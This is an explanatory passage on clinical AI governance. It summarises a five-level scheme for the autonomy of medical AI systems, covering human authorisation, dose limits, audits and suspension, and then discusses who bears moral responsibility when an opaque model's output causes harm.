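The same model can need different safeguards depending on what it is allowed to do. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu, Journal of Medical Internet Research, November 2026) proposes five levels of clinical autonomy. Each level applies to a particular task and action within a hospital's routine, so one product can sit at several levels. A retinal model gives advice if a doctor reads every photograph, but it has more authority if it sends results straight to patients.

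The examples and requirements in this table show how the acceptance questions could apply at each level. They are not part of the proposal. Each level would also include the requirements of the levels above it in the table.

| Level | Example | Possible requirement for an opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| A0: informational support | Finds earlier scans and relevant guidelines | Accurate, up-to-date sources |
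| A1: advisory decision support | Suggests a diagnosis to a radiologist | A gain at the same referral rate, and tests of how clinicians use the advice |
| A2: human-confirmed execution | Prepares a prescription for a doctor to approve | Evidence that doctors catch wrong prescriptions before approving them |
| A3: bounded delegated action | Adjusts insulin within limits set by a clinician | Very few confident errors, audits at each site and a rehearsed shutdown |
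| A4: adaptive autonomous management | Revises a patient's long-term treatment as circumstances change | A randomised trial, and new tests when the system's scope changes |

The steps that matter most are A2 and A3. At A2, the system begins to prepare actions that it can carry out once a person authorises them. Liu says this authorisation must be explicit, informed and specific to the case. This standard is hard to meet with an opaque model, because a doctor who can't tell why it chose a drug may not be well enough informed to approve it. At A3, the system acts without anyone approving the individual case, so its limits have to replace the doctor's approval as the safeguard, as UpDoc's maximum doses and locks do for insulin.

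Liu also suggests that hospitals record what a system may do and under what conditions, and prepare a safety case that justifies what the system is allowed to do with evidence from the site where it will be used. If those conditions are no longer met, the hospital should withhold the action, move the system to a lower level of autonomy or suspend it. For example, a site with a new scanner could move its retinal model from A3 to A1 until an audit shows that the error rate is still low. Greater autonomy is optional under the proposal, so a hospital can stay at A1 or A2 permanently.

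Nobody has yet shown that the scheme works. Liu calls for independent tests of whether different people would assign the same level to a system, how much work the scheme would create and how it would affect care. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* uses a different scheme, with levels from L0 to L5, but also places the critical change at level 3, where the system moves from giving advice to carrying out delegated actions. According to *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, existing frameworks don't clearly define how oversight should increase with autonomy.

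### Who answers for errors

Many philosophers think people are morally responsible for an action only if they controlled it and understood it well enough. Habli and colleagues apply these conditions to a doctor who follows an opaque model's advice. The doctor controls the final decision, but she doesn't control how the model reached its recommendation and can't fully understand how it did. She can work out her own answer first, in which case the model adds little, or she can accept its advice blindly.

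Habli and colleagues conclude that developers and safety engineers should share moral accountability for harm, though they accept that none of these people fully meets the traditional conditions for it either. They leave legal liability aside.

The dilemma doesn't arise for cases that the system refers to a clinician without a prediction. If the system releases a label and no clinician sees the case, it makes little sense to blame a clinician for an error. Responsibility has to rest with the people who built the system, approved it and set its thresholds.

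*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) analysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. Accountability lay largely with institutions, but the clinicians reported limited legal and organisational support for dealing with AI errors. The sample is small and comes from specialist centres, so other hospitals may offer more support.

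A hospital can settle some of this before launch by writing down who is responsible for each decision. The manufacturer could be responsible for the accuracy it claims, and the committee that approves the system could be responsible for its thresholds and for having enough clinicians to take the referrals. The record should also name who monitors the error rate at each site, so that someone is responsible for noticing if it rises from 2% to 15%.
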